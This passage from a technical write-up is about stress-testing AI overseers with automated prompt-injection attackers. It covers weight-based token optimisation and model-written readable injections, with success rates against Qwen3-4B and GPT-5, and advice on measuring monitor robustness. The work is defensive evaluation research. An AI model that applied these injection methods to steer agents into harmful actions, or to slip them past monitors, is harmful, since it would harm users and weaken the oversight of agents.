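A defender can reuse these benchmarks, for instance by recording the AgentDojo runs in which an agent did harm and then replacing the text around its actions. Adaptive tests are rarer. *guardscope* (2026) found only one published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces a written policy on an agent's actions. The monitor withstood the attacks, but the test used a single attack template.

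### Automated attackers

To test an overseer against an adaptive attacker, the defender needs a program that writes new text and revises it based on the overseer's responses, without changing the recorded actions.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested two such programs on agents in 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. One program used a model's weights to adjust individual tokens. The other had a language model write and revise readable text without access to the weights. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, the readable text succeeded in up to 45.2% of attempts and the adjusted tokens in up to 24.1%. Defenders can therefore run the more effective method on a closed model, whose weights they can't access.

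GPT-5 was much more robust, but its results depend on how one counts successes. Hofer and colleagues made four attempts to develop an attack and ran each result six times. Reusable text, written to work across many tasks, succeeded in 4.7% of runs but worked at least once on 30% of the pairings. Text tailored to each pairing succeeded in almost the same share of runs, 4.5%, but worked at least once on about 14% of the pairings. A defender should report both figures, because an attacker who can keep trying cares about whether an attack works at least once.

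If the overseer is inconsistent, counting an attack as successful when any one of many attempts works also exaggerates the effect of planted text. Suppose the overseer misses a harmful payment 5% of the time, regardless of the email's content. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The defender should give the neutral text the same number of attempts and repeat each apparently successful attack in new runs.

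A weak automated attacker can make an overseer look safe. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write the reusable text, the text's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Some attacking models also refused to write attacks, so a failed attack may reflect the attacker's safety training more than the target's strength.

A defender should attack the actual overseer, in its actual role, rather than practise on a different model. Adjusted tokens that worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The defender should also keep some cases aside to test whether the attack works beyond those used to develop it. The reusable text failed completely against GPT-5 on travel tasks, which Hofer and colleagues had left out when developing it.

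Automated attackers need a reliable score to work towards. Hofer and colleagues used a language model to guide the search, but only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it scored as successful had worked. They could measure this because AgentDojo checks what the agent did. In a fixed-action test, the defender knows which step was harmful. Ordinary software can therefore check the overseer's verdict and cited step, but checking for omissions still requires a closer reading of the report.

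These experiments tested whether agents obeyed instructions, not whether overseers missed harm, and GPT-5 is now several versions old. Defenders should repeat the whole test when they change models, even if the average score stays the same. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the average moved by only 0.18 points, but 38.3% of individual outcomes changed.
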